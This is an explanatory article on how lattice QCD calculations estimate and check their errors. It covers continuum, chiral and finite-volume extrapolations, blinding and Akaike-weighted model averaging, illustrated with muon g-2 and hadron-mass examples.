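# Error budgets, blind analysis and FLAG averages: how lattice QCD checks its results, and whether automated AI research could do the same

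## How a lattice calculation works and why its errors are hard to see

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons, neutrons and the many short-lived particles that accelerators produce, all of which are called hadrons. Lattice QCD calculates the properties of hadrons by simulating the strong force on a grid of points in space and time. Physicists have had the equations of QCD since the early 1970s, but getting numbers out of them is hard, and many of those numbers can't be measured directly. For example, nobody can weigh a single quark, because quarks never appear outside hadrons. People who compute a quark mass therefore have to judge its accuracy largely by checking the calculation itself.

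In most of particle physics, theorists expand a quantity in powers of the strength of the force and keep the first few terms. This works very well for electromagnetism, whose strength is about 1/137. The strong force is weak at high energies but grows as the energy falls, so at the energies that matter inside a proton the later terms stop shrinking and the expansion fails. In 1974 Kenneth Wilson proposed a method that avoids the expansion by defining the theory on a grid. *Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics* (Davies, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for the Particle Data Group's standard reference work. Quark fields sit on the points of the grid, and the fields of the gluons, which carry the force, sit on the links between neighbouring points. The distance between neighbouring points, called the lattice spacing, *a*, is usually 0.05 to 0.12 femtometres (fm), while a proton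 is a little under 2 fm across. The theory on the grid becomes ordinary QCD as the spacing goes to zero.

### From gluon fields to a number

Quantum theory requires a sum over every possible arrangement of the fields. Lattice physicists first replace ordinary time with imaginary, or "Euclidean", time, which turns an oscillating weight in the sum into a positive one that can serve as a probability. The sum is still far too large to do directly, because a grid of 64 points in each direction of space and 128 in time has about a billion variables. Instead, the computer generates a long chain of gluon field configurations, in which the more probable ones turn up more often, and averages over them. An ensemble is a stored set of configurations at one choice of spacing, volume and quark masses. Davies and colleagues say that groups usually aim for about a thousand independent configurations. Generating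 an ensemble takes a lot of computing time, so groups reuse ensembles for many quantities and often share them, which means two published results may rest on the same configurations.

On each configuration the analyst then measures correlation functions. In the simplest case one creates a particle at one time, removes it a time *t* later, and records how strongly the two events are connected. The average is a sum of decaying exponentials, one for each state with the right properties:

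C(t) = A₀ e^(−E₀t) + A₁ e^(−E₁t) + …

At large *t* only the lightest state remains. The rate at which the curve falls gives that particle's mass, and the coefficient in front gives a matrix element, a number that describes, for example, how readily the particle decays. But heavier states contaminate the curve at small *t*, and for most particles noise swamps it at large *t*. The analyst has to pick a range in between or fit several exponentials at once, and reasonable analysts will choose differently.

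The output so far has no units. Scale setting supplies them by matching one computed quantity to its known value. *An update of Euclidean windows of the hadronic vacuum polarization* (Blum, Boyle and colleagues, 2023) uses three main ensembles. On the coarsest, the mass of the Omega baryon (a particle of three strange quarks) is about 0.97 in units of the inverse spacing. The real particle has a mass of 1.672 GeV, so the spacing is 0.114 fm. The analyst sets the quark masses in a similar way, adjusting them until the computed masses of particles such as the pion and kaon match their measured values. Each of these inputs uses up one experimental measurement, and all other results are predictions.

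A mistake in the scale affects nearly every later result. *FLAG Review 2024* (Aoki, Blum and colleagues, 2024), the latest survey by the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG), which rates and averages lattice results, lists uncertainty in the lattice spacing among the major sources of error for a wide range of quantities. A mistake in the scale can also go unnoticed. While preparing *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (2024), the collaboration worried that heavier states might have distorted its value for the Omega mass without its noticing, so it redid the scale setting using the pion decay rate instead.

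The results must then be corrected for the differences between the simulation and the real world. The continuum extrapolation uses results at several lattice spacings to infer the value at zero spacing. The chiral extrapolation uses results at several quark masses to infer the value at the physical masses. Light quarks take a lot of computing time to simulate, so for a long time groups used quarks that were too heavy and extrapolated down, labelling each ensemble by its pion mass. Many groups now simulate at or very near the physical masses, which makes this step short or unnecessary. The last correction is for the finite-volume effect. The simulated box is only a few femtometres wide, so pions can leave through one side and re-enter through the other, which shifts the result. Blum and colleagues' three main ensembles give an idea of the sizes involved.

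| Ensemble | Lattice spacing (fm) | Grid (space × time) | Box length (fm) | Pion mass (MeV) | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48I | 0.114 | 48³ × 96 | 5.5 | 139 | 386 |
| 64I | 0.084 | 64³ × 128 | 5.4 | 139 | 238 |
| 96I | 0.073 | 96³ × 192 | 7.0 | 131 | 33 |

The finest grid has sixteen times as many points as the coarsest but less than a tenth as many configurations. This is a problem because the finest ensemble is closest to the answer. It has only 33 configurations, so Blum and colleagues had to use a different method to estimate its statistical error.

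### Many ways to put a quark on a grid

A discretisation is a method for putting quarks and gluons on the grid, and there is no single right one for quarks. The most obvious method produces sixteen particles in four dimensions where there should be one. Wilson's remedy makes the fifteen extra particles so heavy that they drop out, but it damages chiral symmetry (a symmetry between left- and right-handed quarks that holds when quarks are nearly massless) and introduces errors proportional to the grid spacing. "Improved" Wilson quarks remove those errors. Staggered quarks need little computing and reduce the sixteen particles to four. To get from four to one, practitioners take a fourth root inside the calculation. Davies and colleagues concede that the validity of this step is not obvious, though theoretical arguments and numerical evidence support it. Domain-wall quarks use a fictitious fifth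 dimension to keep chiral symmetry almost intact, but they need more computing.

These recipes give different answers at any nonzero spacing, but all valid ones should agree at zero spacing, a property known as universality. This lets researchers test their results without an experiment. If two recipes with quite different flaws extrapolate to the same number, the extrapolations have probably removed the errors those flaws cause.

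### Two kinds of error

Statistical error arises because an ensemble is a finite sample. It falls as one over the square root of the number of independent configurations, so four times the data halves it, and its size can be estimated from the scatter of the data. But neighbouring configurations in the chain resemble each other, sometimes over a very long stretch, and an analyst who underestimates this correlation will quote too small an error.

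Systematic error depends on choices such as the lattice spacings, the box size, the fit range, the extrapolation formula and which effects are left out. Adding configurations does not reduce it, and only narrows the error bar around a value that may be wrong. The clearest historical case is the "quenched" approximation. Until the 1990s most large simulations omitted the quark–antiquark pairs that constantly appear and vanish in the vacuum, because including them took too much computing power, and more sampling could not have corrected the results. *Lattice QCD comes of age*, a set of lecture slides (El-Khadra, 2026), gives the example of the B_c meson, a particle made of a bottom and a charm quark. An old quenched calculation of its mass was essentially in conflict with the later measurement. In November 2004 a calculation that included the pairs gave 6,304 MeV. Soon afterwards the CDF experiment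 at Fermilab announced 6,287 ± 5 MeV, slightly more than one standard deviation away once the calculation's uncertainty is counted, which is a cleaner check than most lattice results ever get.

### Why a wrong extrapolation can look healthy

Nobody has data at zero spacing, so the end point of a continuum extrapolation can't be checked directly. Suppose, for example, that the grid error is mostly proportional to *a*², with an additional *a*⁴ piece worth 1 percent of the result at 0.114 fm. An analyst who has only the first two ensembles in the table plots the results against *a*² and draws a straight line through both points. The line reaches zero spacing about half a percent from the truth. Adding the third ensemble would do little to reveal the problem, because its point would lie only about 0.07 percent off the line, which is smaller than the error bar on almost any lattice result. The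 fit would pass the usual statistical tests even though its answer was wrong by several times 0.07 percent.

The RBC/UKQCD collaboration, to which Blum and colleagues belong, had based an earlier continuum extrapolation on exactly two points. For the 2023 update they used 24: three spacings, each with two versions of the quark current, two ways of normalising it and two versions of a weight function. The 24 points are far from independent, since they all come from the same three ensembles. But the eight variants approach zero spacing along different curves and have to meet there, which makes a bad extrapolation easier to detect.

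Underestimated errors sometimes come to light. For the decays of B mesons into lighter particles, Davies and colleagues report that results from different groups do not always agree within their quoted errors. They infer that some systematic uncertainties were too small, and name the extrapolation in the light-quark mass as one possible cause.

Knowing the expected answer makes this worse. An analyst can usually justify dropping the coarsest ensemble, adding an *a*⁴ term or shifting a fit range. If the first result is far from what others have found, it is natural to look for a bug and try another fit, whereas if it is close, it is natural to write the paper. Neither reaction need be dishonest. But analysts then find the mistakes that push a result away from the expected value and miss those that push it closer, so published results agree better than they should. Davies and colleagues call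 this comparison bias. More and more lattice groups now guard against it with blinding, which hides the true result until the analysis is fixed.

### The muon's magnetism

The magnetic strength of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, has tested these habits harder than most quantities. Physicists express this strength as a number *g*. The simplest theory gives exactly 2, and quantum effects add about 0.1 percent. In one of those effects, hadronic vacuum polarisation, the muon emits a photon that briefly turns into a quark and an antiquark, which then merge back into a photon. This contribution is a small part of the total, but it dominates the uncertainty of the theoretical prediction. To calculate it on the lattice, physicists measure the correlation function C(t) of the electromagnetic current, multiply it by a known weight w(t), and sum over all time separations *t*. Noise and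 finite-volume effects make large separations less reliable, and the coarseness of the grid does the same to very short ones. RBC/UKQCD therefore introduced time windows in *Calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarization contribution* (2018). The intermediate window keeps separations from 0.4 to 1.0 fm (time here is measured as the distance light covers), with edges smoothed over a width of 0.15 fm. Its contribution is the sum over *t* of w(t) C(t) [Θ(t, 0.4 fm) − Θ(t, 1.0 fm)], where Θ(t, t′) = ½ [1 + tanh((t − t′)/0.15 fm)]. The bracket is close to one in the middle of the window, about one half at each edge, and fades to zero outside.

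The errors in this window are small, which makes it useful for comparing different groups' results, but bias was a real danger. When Blum and colleagues set out to update their published 2018 result, two other published values differed from each other by 3.7 standard deviations. A lower result would have matched one of these and a higher result the other, so anyone who could see the number while working would have known which value each analysis choice favoured.

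Several large collaborations have computed the window using different discretisations. RBC/UKQCD uses domain-wall quarks, and the Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal collaboration (BMW) uses staggered quarks. The Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC collaborations use a "highly improved" version of staggered quarks in their joint paper *Light-quark connected intermediate-window contributions to the muon g-2 hadronic vacuum polarization* (2023). The Mainz group used improved Wilson quarks at six lattice spacings, all below 0.1 fm, in *Intermediate window observable for the hadronic vacuum polarization contribution* (Cè, Gérardin and colleagues, 2022). Davies and colleagues count eight groups and six quark discretisations for the largest part of the window, with precisions between 0.2 and 1 percent.

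To compare results at that level, the groups must first agree on what they are computing. Most simulations use isospin-symmetric QCD, a simplification that gives the up and down quarks the same mass and leaves out their electric charges. Corrections for these differences are made afterwards and are typically around one percent. Experiments cannot measure quantities in isospin-symmetric QCD because it does not exist in nature, and its quark masses are partly a matter of convention. Aoki and colleagues stress that only the full physical quantity has an unambiguous value, and that how much of it is assigned to QCD and how much to electromagnetism depends on the definition. Two correct calculations can therefore disagree because they define the simplified theory slightly differently. Blum and colleagues addressed this by giving their result in both their own collaboration's convention and BMW's.

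## What theory says about how each error shrinks

To extrapolate, an analyst needs a formula for how a result depends on the spacing, the quark masses and the box size. Many formulas can fit a handful of noisy points but extrapolate to different answers, so lattice physicists take the formula from theory where they can. They usually use an effective theory, which describes only low-energy physics and represents the effects of everything else with a few unknown constants. Symmetry determines which terms the theory may contain. Aoki and colleagues describe the standard choices, which are Symanzik's effective theory for the spacing and chiral perturbation theory for the quark masses and often for the box size.

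### The lattice spacing

In the early 1980s Kurt Symanzik argued that at low energies a theory on a fine grid behaves like the ordinary theory with some small extra interactions. For QCD with an improved discretisation this reads

L_eff = L_QCD + a² (c₁O₁ + c₂O₂ + …) + higher powers of a

L_QCD is the Lagrangian of ordinary QCD, the expression that defines the theory. The O's are extra interactions that the symmetries of the grid allow, and the c's are numbers. Some of the O's depend on direction, because a grid has preferred axes and empty space does not. A computed quantity Q then behaves as

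Q(a) = Q(0) [1 + k₂a² + k₄a⁴ + …]

though Wilson quarks also allow a term in a³. Nobody knows k₂ and k₄ beforehand. Davies and colleagues put the leading error at roughly a²Λ², where Λ is a typical energy in the problem, about 300 MeV for many quantities. That makes 2.3 percent at 0.1 fm and 0.6 percent at 0.05 fm, but the real coefficient could easily be several times larger or smaller. So the theory supplies the form of the error, and its size has to come from the data.

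The same expansion also suggests reducing the error by adding terms to the lattice theory, with strengths tuned to cancel the O's. The simplest version, "tree-level" improvement, leaves errors proportional to α_s a², where α_s is the strength of the strong force at distances around the lattice spacing.

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose the true behaviour of some quantity is

Q(a) = 200 (1 + 2a² − 40a⁴), with a in fm

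so the right answer is 200. Simulations without any noise would give 204.10 at 0.12 fm, 202.72 at 0.09 fm and 201.34 at 0.06 fm.

| Fit | Spacings used (fm) | Value at zero spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in a² | 0.12, 0.09 | 200.93 |
| Straight line in a² | 0.09, 0.06 | 200.23 |
| a² and a⁴ terms | 0.12, 0.09, 0.06 | 200.00 |

The first line is wrong by almost half a percent, and nothing in the fit shows it, because a line has two adjustable numbers and can go through any two points exactly. Here the line is 200.93 + 220a², but the curves 200 + 400a² − 8000a⁴ and 201.87 + 40a² + 8000a⁴ go through the same two points. Smaller error bars on those points would not help to choose among the three.

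A little algebra shows where the mistake comes from. A straight line through spacings a₁ and a₂ reaches zero spacing at

Q(0) [1 − k₄ a₁² a₂²]

The coefficient k₂ has dropped out, so the only unknown coefficient left in the mistake is k₄, which two points can't determine. Replacing the 0.12 fm simulation with a finer one at 0.06 fm divides the mistake by four.

Adding the a⁴ term to the fit can remove the line's bias, but it amplifies statistical noise. Suppose each of the three results has an independent statistical error of 0.2, or 0.1 percent. The line through the two finest points then has an error of 0.39 at zero spacing, and the three-point fit has an error of 0.61. With that much noise, the line lands closer to the truth on average despite its bias. The three-point fit does better only when the error on each point is below about 0.1. That threshold depends on k₄, so an analyst who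 doesn't know k₄ can't tell which fit is likely to be closer. Like the line, the three-point fit passes exactly through all its points, so it would hide an a⁶ term. Collaborations usually try several fits and include the spread in the quoted error.

Something close to this happened to the intermediate window of the muon calculation. In 2018, RBC/UKQCD drew a line through results at two lattice spacings and obtained 202.9 ± 1.4, in units of 10⁻¹⁰, for the window's largest part. In the update, Blum and colleagues used 24 points and obtained 206.36, with statistical and continuum errors of about 0.4 each. When they repeated the two-point fit at the old spacings, the result was consistent with the 2018 value, so they attribute most of the shift, roughly two standard deviations, to the extrapolation. The old error bar was not unreasonably small, but the two-point line gave a value 1.7 percent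 below the new one.

### Logarithms in the spacing

Plain powers of a are what one expects from the classical theory. Quantum effects make the coefficients drift slowly with the spacing, because they depend on the strength of the strong force at the distance a. Husung, Marquard and Sommer (2021), in *The asymptotic approach to the continuum of lattice QCD spectral observables*, calculated this drift for particle masses and similar quantities. Their formula is a sum of terms of the form

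a² × ĉ × M × [2b₀ḡ²(1/a)]^Γ

Here ḡ²(1/a) is the squared coupling of the strong force at the energy 1/a, and b₀ is a known constant. At small spacing the bracket is approximately 1/ln(1/aΛ), where Λ now denotes the intrinsic energy scale of QCD, so physicists call these corrections logarithmic. The exponent Γ comes from perturbation theory, which works here because the force is weak at short distances. The number ĉ depends on the discretisation, and Husung and colleagues could calculate it in many cases. The factor M is different for every quantity, and only a simulation can determine it.

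A positive exponent makes the error vanish faster than a², and a negative one makes it vanish more slowly, as *Asymptotic behavior of cutoff effects in Yang-Mills theory* (2019) points out. For example, suppose the squared coupling drops by a fifth when the spacing halves. A pure a² error would then fall by a factor of 4, and the others would fall as follows.

| Exponent Γ | Where it arises | Fall in the error when the spacing halves |
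|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | Improved Wilson quarks and some domain-wall quarks | 4.7 |
| 0 | Plain a² | 4.0 |
| −0.3 | Staggered quarks without the fourth root, worst case | 3.7 |
| −3 | A two-dimensional test model | 2.0 |

Husung and colleagues found no strongly negative exponent in the lattice QCD cases they could work out, which is fairly good news. For improved Wilson quarks with three light flavours, a single term with exponent 0.76 should dominate. Several terms with different exponents contribute for the version of domain-wall quarks that RBC/UKQCD uses, and theory alone does not determine which one dominates.

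Staggered quarks were the main gap in 2021. Husung (2025), in *Logarithmic corrections to O(a^2) effects in lattice QCD with unrooted Staggered quarks*, has since found a most negative exponent of about −0.3 for four flavours, and expects the terms responsible to be weaker by one further power of the coupling. However, this result is for staggered quarks without the fourth root, and the large simulations take the root. Husung (2022), in *Asymptotic lattice spacing dependence of spectral quantities in lattice QCD*, warns that quantities other than masses need additional exponents, which come from the operators used in the measurement. *Lattice artifacts of local fermion bilinears up to O(a^2)* (2024) deals with the simplest of these operators, including the kind of current used to build the muon window.

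In practice analysts use this knowledge rather crudely. Half of the eight fits in Blum and colleagues' final prescription replace a² with α_s a², which amounts to setting the exponent of α_s to one. This tests whether the logarithms matter at the precision of the data, without assuming that the exponents are known exactly.

### How near is near enough

All of these expansions hold only close enough to the limit, and the data may not show whether the simulations are close enough. The best example is the O(3) sigma model, the two-dimensional test model in the last row of the table. Like QCD, it has a force that weakens at short distances, and physicists can calculate some of its properties exactly. Symanzik's theory predicts errors proportional to a², but precise simulations gave errors that looked proportional to a over a wide range of spacings.

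In *Logarithmic corrections to O(a^2) lattice artifacts*, Balog, Niedermayer and Weisz (2009) compared two fits to these data after subtracting the exact answer. A fit that started with a linear term worked well, with a χ² per degree of freedom of 0.9, while a fit with a², a² ln a and a⁴ terms worked badly, with 7.7. Yet the a² prediction was correct. The leading error is a² times the cube of a logarithm, which looks like a straight line in a over the range of the simulations. With the next terms in the series included, the formula described the data well. Choosing between the two fits by χ² would have given the wrong form, and finding the right one took a long calculation by hand. Reassuringly, two different discretisations still agreed on the same limit.

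QCD has much milder exponents, but Husung notes that α_s is still around 0.2 at the energies that correspond to current lattice spacings. Perturbation theory only begins to work there, so the leading logarithms may not be sufficient. The 2021 paper concludes that checking universality is more important than ever.

The same limit is clearer for heavy quarks, whose errors grow with the product of the quark mass and the spacing. At a spacing of 0.1 fm, this product is about 0.76 for a charm quark and 2.3 for a bottom quark, and an expansion in powers of 2.3 is useless. Davies and colleagues explain that bottom quarks therefore need other methods on all but the finest grids. One of these, non-relativistic QCD, treats the bottom quark as slow-moving. It stops working if the spacing becomes too small, so its users have to estimate the grid error because they cannot remove it by extrapolating to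 zero spacing.

### The quark masses

The theory for the second extrapolation starts from the pion. If the up and down quarks had no mass, the pion would have none either, because of the way QCD breaks chiral symmetry. Real pions are therefore much lighter than other hadrons, and they dominate physics at the lowest energies. Chiral perturbation theory treats pions as the basic particles and expands in their masses and momenta. The natural expansion parameter is

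x = M_π² / (4πF)²

where F, about 92 MeV, measures how strongly pions couple to the weak force. Since M_π² is nearly proportional to the light-quark mass, an expansion in x is an expansion in the quark mass. At the physical pion mass of 135 MeV x is 0.014, at 300 MeV it is 0.067, and at 400 MeV it is 0.12.

Clouds of virtual pions around every hadron add terms like x ln x to the simple powers of x. These are the chiral logarithms. The pion's own decay constant is the textbook case:

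F_π = F [1 + x ln(Λ₄²/M_π²) + …]

Theory again gives the functional form but not every constant in it. Symmetry fixes the coefficient of the logarithm but does not determine Λ₄, which is roughly 1.2 GeV.

The logarithm makes the curve steeper as the pion gets lighter, which is where the older simulations had no data. If the formula is exact, with 4πF = 1.16 GeV and Λ₄ = 1.2 GeV, a straight line in M_π² through results at 300 and 400 MeV is 4.6 percent too high at 135 MeV. A line through results at 200 and 300 MeV is 1.2 percent too high. Simulating at the physical mass, 135 MeV, removes this error because no extrapolation is needed. Nobody has to know the higher terms of the series or judge whether the series still works at 400 MeV. Davies and colleagues now count this error as subdominant for calculations at or very near the physical masses.

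Older calculations often extrapolated in quark mass and lattice spacing together, by combining chiral perturbation theory with Symanzik's theory. Aoki and colleagues note that the combined formula depends on the discretisation, so a group can't just reuse another group's fit function. Physical quark masses create other difficulties, because a lighter pion needs a bigger box and, for protons and neutrons, makes the signal noisier.

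### The volume

Most simulated boxes are periodic, meaning they wrap around, so a virtual pion can travel around the box and interact with the hadron it came from. In quantum theory, the effect of such a trip falls exponentially with the pion's mass times the distance, so the error contains the factor exp(−M_πL), where L is the box length. Converting units (197 MeV corresponds to 1/fm) makes M_πL a pure number.

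The exponential is not the whole story. Light pions also interact more weakly, and in chiral perturbation theory the leading error goes as

M_π² exp(−M_πL)

Aoki and colleagues use this to compare simulations at different masses. A simulation with a 135 MeV pion and M_πL = 3.2 (a 4.7 fm box) is about as good as one with a 200 MeV pion and M_πL = 4 (a 3.9 fm box). The exponential factor is 2.2 times larger in the first, since exp(−3.2) is 0.041 and exp(−4) is 0.018, but the squared pion mass is only 0.46 times as large, and 0.46 × 2.2 is 1.01.

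Davies and colleagues expect volume errors below one percent for masses and other simple properties of single hadrons once M_πL reaches about 4. The muon's hadronic vacuum polarisation is more sensitive to volume. Aubin, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Finite-volume effects in the hadronic vacuum polarization*, found effects of a few percent even when M_πL is about 4. They also found that leading-order chiral perturbation theory describes the vacuum polarisation badly but its volume dependence much better.

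Hansen and Patella (2019), in *Finite-volume effects in (g-2)^HVP,LO_μ*, then derived the leading term without relying on a chiral expansion. This term is the exponential for one trip of a pion around the box, multiplied by the amplitude for that pion to scatter a photon straight ahead, and averaged over energies with the weight appropriate to the muon. The scattering amplitude is the infinite-volume one, and nearly all of the effect comes from the part that depends on the pion's form factor, which describes how its charge is spread out and is known from both experiments and other simulations. Trips that wind around two directions of the box at once are longer and contribute at order exp(−√2 M_πL).

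| M_πL | Error with a point-like pion (%) | Error with a realistic pion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The middle column agrees with leading-order chiral perturbation theory. At M_πL = 4 it has the right exponential but is still too small by a factor of two. The realistic error, in the last column, approaches a pure exponential slowly. It falls by a factor of only 1.5 between M_πL = 4 and 5, and by 2.2 between 7 and 8, while a pure exponential would fall by 2.7 at each step. Fitting a pure exponential to simulations of two small boxes would therefore give a wrong extrapolation.

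Most of the error comes from large time separations. At the physical pion mass and M_πL = 4, Hansen and Patella find that separations below 1 fm contribute only 0.06 of the 1.26 percent error. This is a large part of why the intermediate window is much easier to compute than the full quantity. At long times, a single trip around the box is not enough to describe the effect. *The hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2017) finds that many winding terms matter beyond 1 fm, and that the error from times above 1.4 fm drops to about one percent only when M_πL is near 6.

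The direct test is to repeat a simulation in a larger box. *Finite-volume correction on the hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to muon g-2* (Izubuchi, Kuramashi and colleagues, 2018) did this with boxes of 5.4 and 8.1 fm and a pion mass of 146 MeV. It found a difference of 10 ± 26 in units of 10⁻¹⁰, where the total contribution is about 700. Hansen and Patella's leading term would predict a difference of around 6. The measurement is consistent with that prediction, but also with no effect or one several times larger, so at sub-percent precision the correction rested on theory.

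The exponential law can fail when two or more hadrons share the box, because the box then allows only certain energies for them, and these shift by powers of 1/L. The vacuum polarisation is a borderline case, since two-pion states dominate it at long times. *Anatomy of finite-volume effect on hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to muon g-2* (Itatani, Fukaya and Hashimoto, 2024) argues that these states can produce power-law behaviour in some regions, though its estimate of the total effect is consistent with earlier ones. Hansen and Patella note that replacing the noisy long-time data with a sum over a fixed number of two-pion states introduces a power-law error, even though the original quantity had only an exponential one.

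Finite-volume errors from electromagnetism shrink more slowly, because the photon has no mass and its propagation around the box isn't exponentially suppressed. A periodic box also can't hold a single charged particle, since the electric field lines would have nowhere to end. The common remedy removes the part of the photon field that is constant in space, which is equivalent to spreading a uniform opposite charge through the box. Errors then fall as 1/L, 1/L² and so on. Doubling a box with M_πL = 4 divides exp(−M_πL) by 55, but divides a 1/L error by only 2 and a 1/L³ error by 8. These errors are still manageable because electromagnetic effects are small to begin with and because, for several quantities, such as mass splittings, the leading powers don't depend on the hadron's internal structure, so analysts can calculate and subtract them exactly.

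Errors from volume and spacing can also be confused with each other. In the three main ensembles of Blum and colleagues, M_πL is 3.9 and 3.8 on the two coarser grids and 4.7 on the finest, so exp(−M_πL) is less than half as large on the finest. Without a good volume correction, part of the change from grid to grid would come from the finite volume but look like an effect of the spacing. The collaboration found that its continuum extrapolation was sensitive to how it corrected for volume, and it settled on the Hansen–Patella formula instead of an exponential fitted to its own data.

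### Excited states

Contamination by heavier states is one more error whose form is well understood, and for protons and neutrons (together, nucleons) it is often the hardest to control. For a proton, the heavier state may be a proton accompanied by a pion. If g is the matrix element the analyst wants, the simulation gives something like

g(τ) = g [1 + B exp(−ΔE τ) + …]

where τ is the time for which the unwanted state has had a chance to decay, ΔE is the energy gap to it, and B is unknown. For a pion, waiting longer works well, because its signal stays clear for a long time.

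For a nucleon, noise swamps the signal before the excited-state contamination has died away. By a standard argument, the ratio of noise to signal grows as exp[(M_N − 3M_π/2)t], where M_N is the nucleon mass. With physical masses this is a factor of about 40 for every femtometre, and making up for it would take some 1,700 times as many configurations. If the gap is twice the pion mass, the contamination falls by only a factor of 4 over the same femtometre. *Nπ-excited state contamination in nucleon 3-point functions using ChPT* (2019) points out that as the pion mass drops, the noise usually increases and the gap shrinks. So the move to physical quark masses, which nearly eliminated the chiral extrapolation, made the excited-state error larger.

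Chiral perturbation theory can estimate B for states with one extra pion. Bär (2017), in *Chiral perturbation theory and nucleon-pion-state contaminations in lattice QCD*, calculated that these states make several nucleon properties come out 5 to 10 percent too high when the nucleon's creation and removal are about 2 fm apart. All the quantities in the study shift upwards, including the axial charge, which governs neutron decay. But Bär found that the separations in the simulations of the time were too short for the theory to apply directly, and at the separations where the formula becomes reliable, the data were mostly noise.

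Analysts can also reduce the contamination in the simulation itself. The variational method combines several operators, some resembling a lone nucleon and others a nucleon with a pion, to create as little of the unwanted state as possible. *Progress on nucleon transition matrix elements with a lattice QCD variational analysis* (Barca, Bali and Collins, 2024) reports a pilot study of this method and compares the results with chiral perturbation theory. The study used a pion mass of about 420 MeV, where the noise is milder and the gap wider than at the physical point.

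## Error budgets inside one calculation

An error budget lists the sources of uncertainty in a result and the size of each. The statistical entry comes from the scatter of the data, but no general rule determines how much an analysis choice matters. So collaborations usually make each choice in several reasonable ways and see how much the result changes.

### 432 analyses of the same data

The BMW collaboration did this on a large scale when it calculated the masses of the proton and other light hadrons in *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses* (Dürr, Fodor and colleagues, 2009). They simulated 14 combinations of quark mass and lattice spacing, with spacings of about 0.125, 0.085 and 0.065 fm. Their lightest pion, at 190 MeV, was heavier than the real one, so they had to extrapolate. They used boxes up to about 4 fm wide to keep M_πL at roughly 4 or more. For one of the 14 combinations,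 they repeated the simulation in boxes from M_πL = 3.5 to 7 and used the volume dependence they found to correct all the others, though the correction was negligible.

The analysis still left several decisions open.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Take ratios to a reference mass, or convert to MeV first | 2 |
| Pion-mass formula | Add a term in M_π³ (from chiral perturbation theory) or in M_π⁴ | 2 |
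| Heaviest pions included | All, up to 560 MeV, or up to 450 MeV | 3 |
| Grid error | Proportional to *a* or to *a*² | 2 |
| Time range for fitting the correlation function | Various starting times | 18 |

That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 18 = 432 complete analyses, and the collaboration ran all of them for every hadron. Experiments had already measured these masses, so an analyst picking fits by hand could easily have chosen the ones that matched experiment. Instead, Dürr and colleagues put all 432 results in a histogram, weighted by how well each fit described the data. They quoted the median as the mass and took the range containing the central 68 percent as the systematic error. They then repeated the procedure on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and took the scatter of the medians as the statistical error.

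For the nucleon this produced 936 MeV, with a statistical error of 25 MeV and a systematic error of 22 MeV. The measured value is 939 MeV. By varying one kind of choice at a time, the collaboration also identified the sources of the systematic error. As fractions of the total, the pion-mass extrapolation contributed 0.90, excited states 0.25, the continuum extrapolation 0.15 and the volume 0.05. The squares of these fractions add up to 1 only roughly, because the choices affect one another. For the Δ, a heavier, short-lived relative of the proton, excited states contributed most, at 0.95.

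These error bars passed a comparison with experiment, a test that most lattice errors are never given. When the mass of the Ξ baryon, a particle containing two strange quarks, is used to set the scale, eight of the nine predicted masses are within one standard deviation of experiment and the ninth is barely outside. If the errors were the right size, about six of the nine should be within one standard deviation. But all nine masses come from the same configurations, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and the result isn't enough to show that the errors were too large.

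The central 68 percent leaves out 16 percent of the weight at each end. If one analysis in ten gave a mass far above the rest, the systematic error would barely change, however large the gap. This helps if the outliers are bad fits, but it is harmful if only they include the right effect.

### Akaike weights

Weighting fits by quality alone favours complicated formulas, since an extra adjustable number nearly always brings the curve closer to the data. Lattice groups now mostly use weights that correct for this. Jay and Neil (2020), in *Bayesian model averaging for analysis of lattice field theory results*, derived the version that many of them follow:

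weight ∝ exp[−½ (χ² + 2k + 2N_cut)]

Here χ² measures the distance between the fit and the data in units of the error bars, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and N_cut is the number of data points the analyst dropped. The expression in round brackets is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), extended to cover dropped data. Lowering the AIC by 2 multiplies the weight by 2.7.

The criterion estimates how well a fitted curve would predict fresh data. On the data used for the fit, a curve with k fitted parameters has a χ² about k lower than the true curve's, because the parameters have adapted to the noise. On fresh data, the same adaptation makes χ² about k higher than the true curve's. The term 2k accounts for the difference. The term 2N_cut follows from the same reasoning, because dropping a point is like giving it its own parameter, which fits the point perfectly but provides no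 information.

After normalising the weights to add up to one, the analyst combines the fits. If fit i has weight pᵢ, result Qᵢ and statistical error σᵢ, then

Q̄ = Σ pᵢQᵢ

σ² = Σ pᵢσᵢ² + Σ pᵢ(Qᵢ − Q̄)²

The first sum in σ² is the average statistical variance. The second is the spread between the fits, which serves as the systematic error. In Bayesian terms, pᵢ is the probability of model i given the data, so Jay and Neil call the method Bayesian model averaging.

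A closely related method keeps the histogram but represents each fit by a bell curve as wide as the fit's statistical error. To separate statistical from systematic error, the analyst increases all the statistical errors by the same factor and checks which part of the total width stays the same. *The isoscalar octet axial form factor of the nucleon from lattice QCD* (2025) reports that a plain weighted average was simpler and gave the same answer.

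The earlier extrapolation example can show how the weights behave. The true value was 200, and the simulations gave 204.10, 202.72 and 201.34 at 0.12, 0.09 and 0.06 fm. We again assume that each result has a statistical error of 0.2.

| Fit | Value at zero spacing | χ² | k | N_cut | AIC | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in *a*², all points | 200.51 ± 0.25 | 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 4.85 | 47% |
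| Line in *a*², coarsest point dropped | 200.23 ± 0.39 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6.00 | 26.5% |
| *a*² and *a*⁴ terms, all points | 200.00 ± 0.61 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6.00 | 26.5% |

The average is 200.30, with a statistical error of 0.41 and a systematic error of 0.21, or 0.46 combined. The line through all three points is too high by two of its own standard deviations, but it gets the largest weight because the data are too noisy to show the curvature. The other two fits lower the average enough to bring it within its error of the truth.

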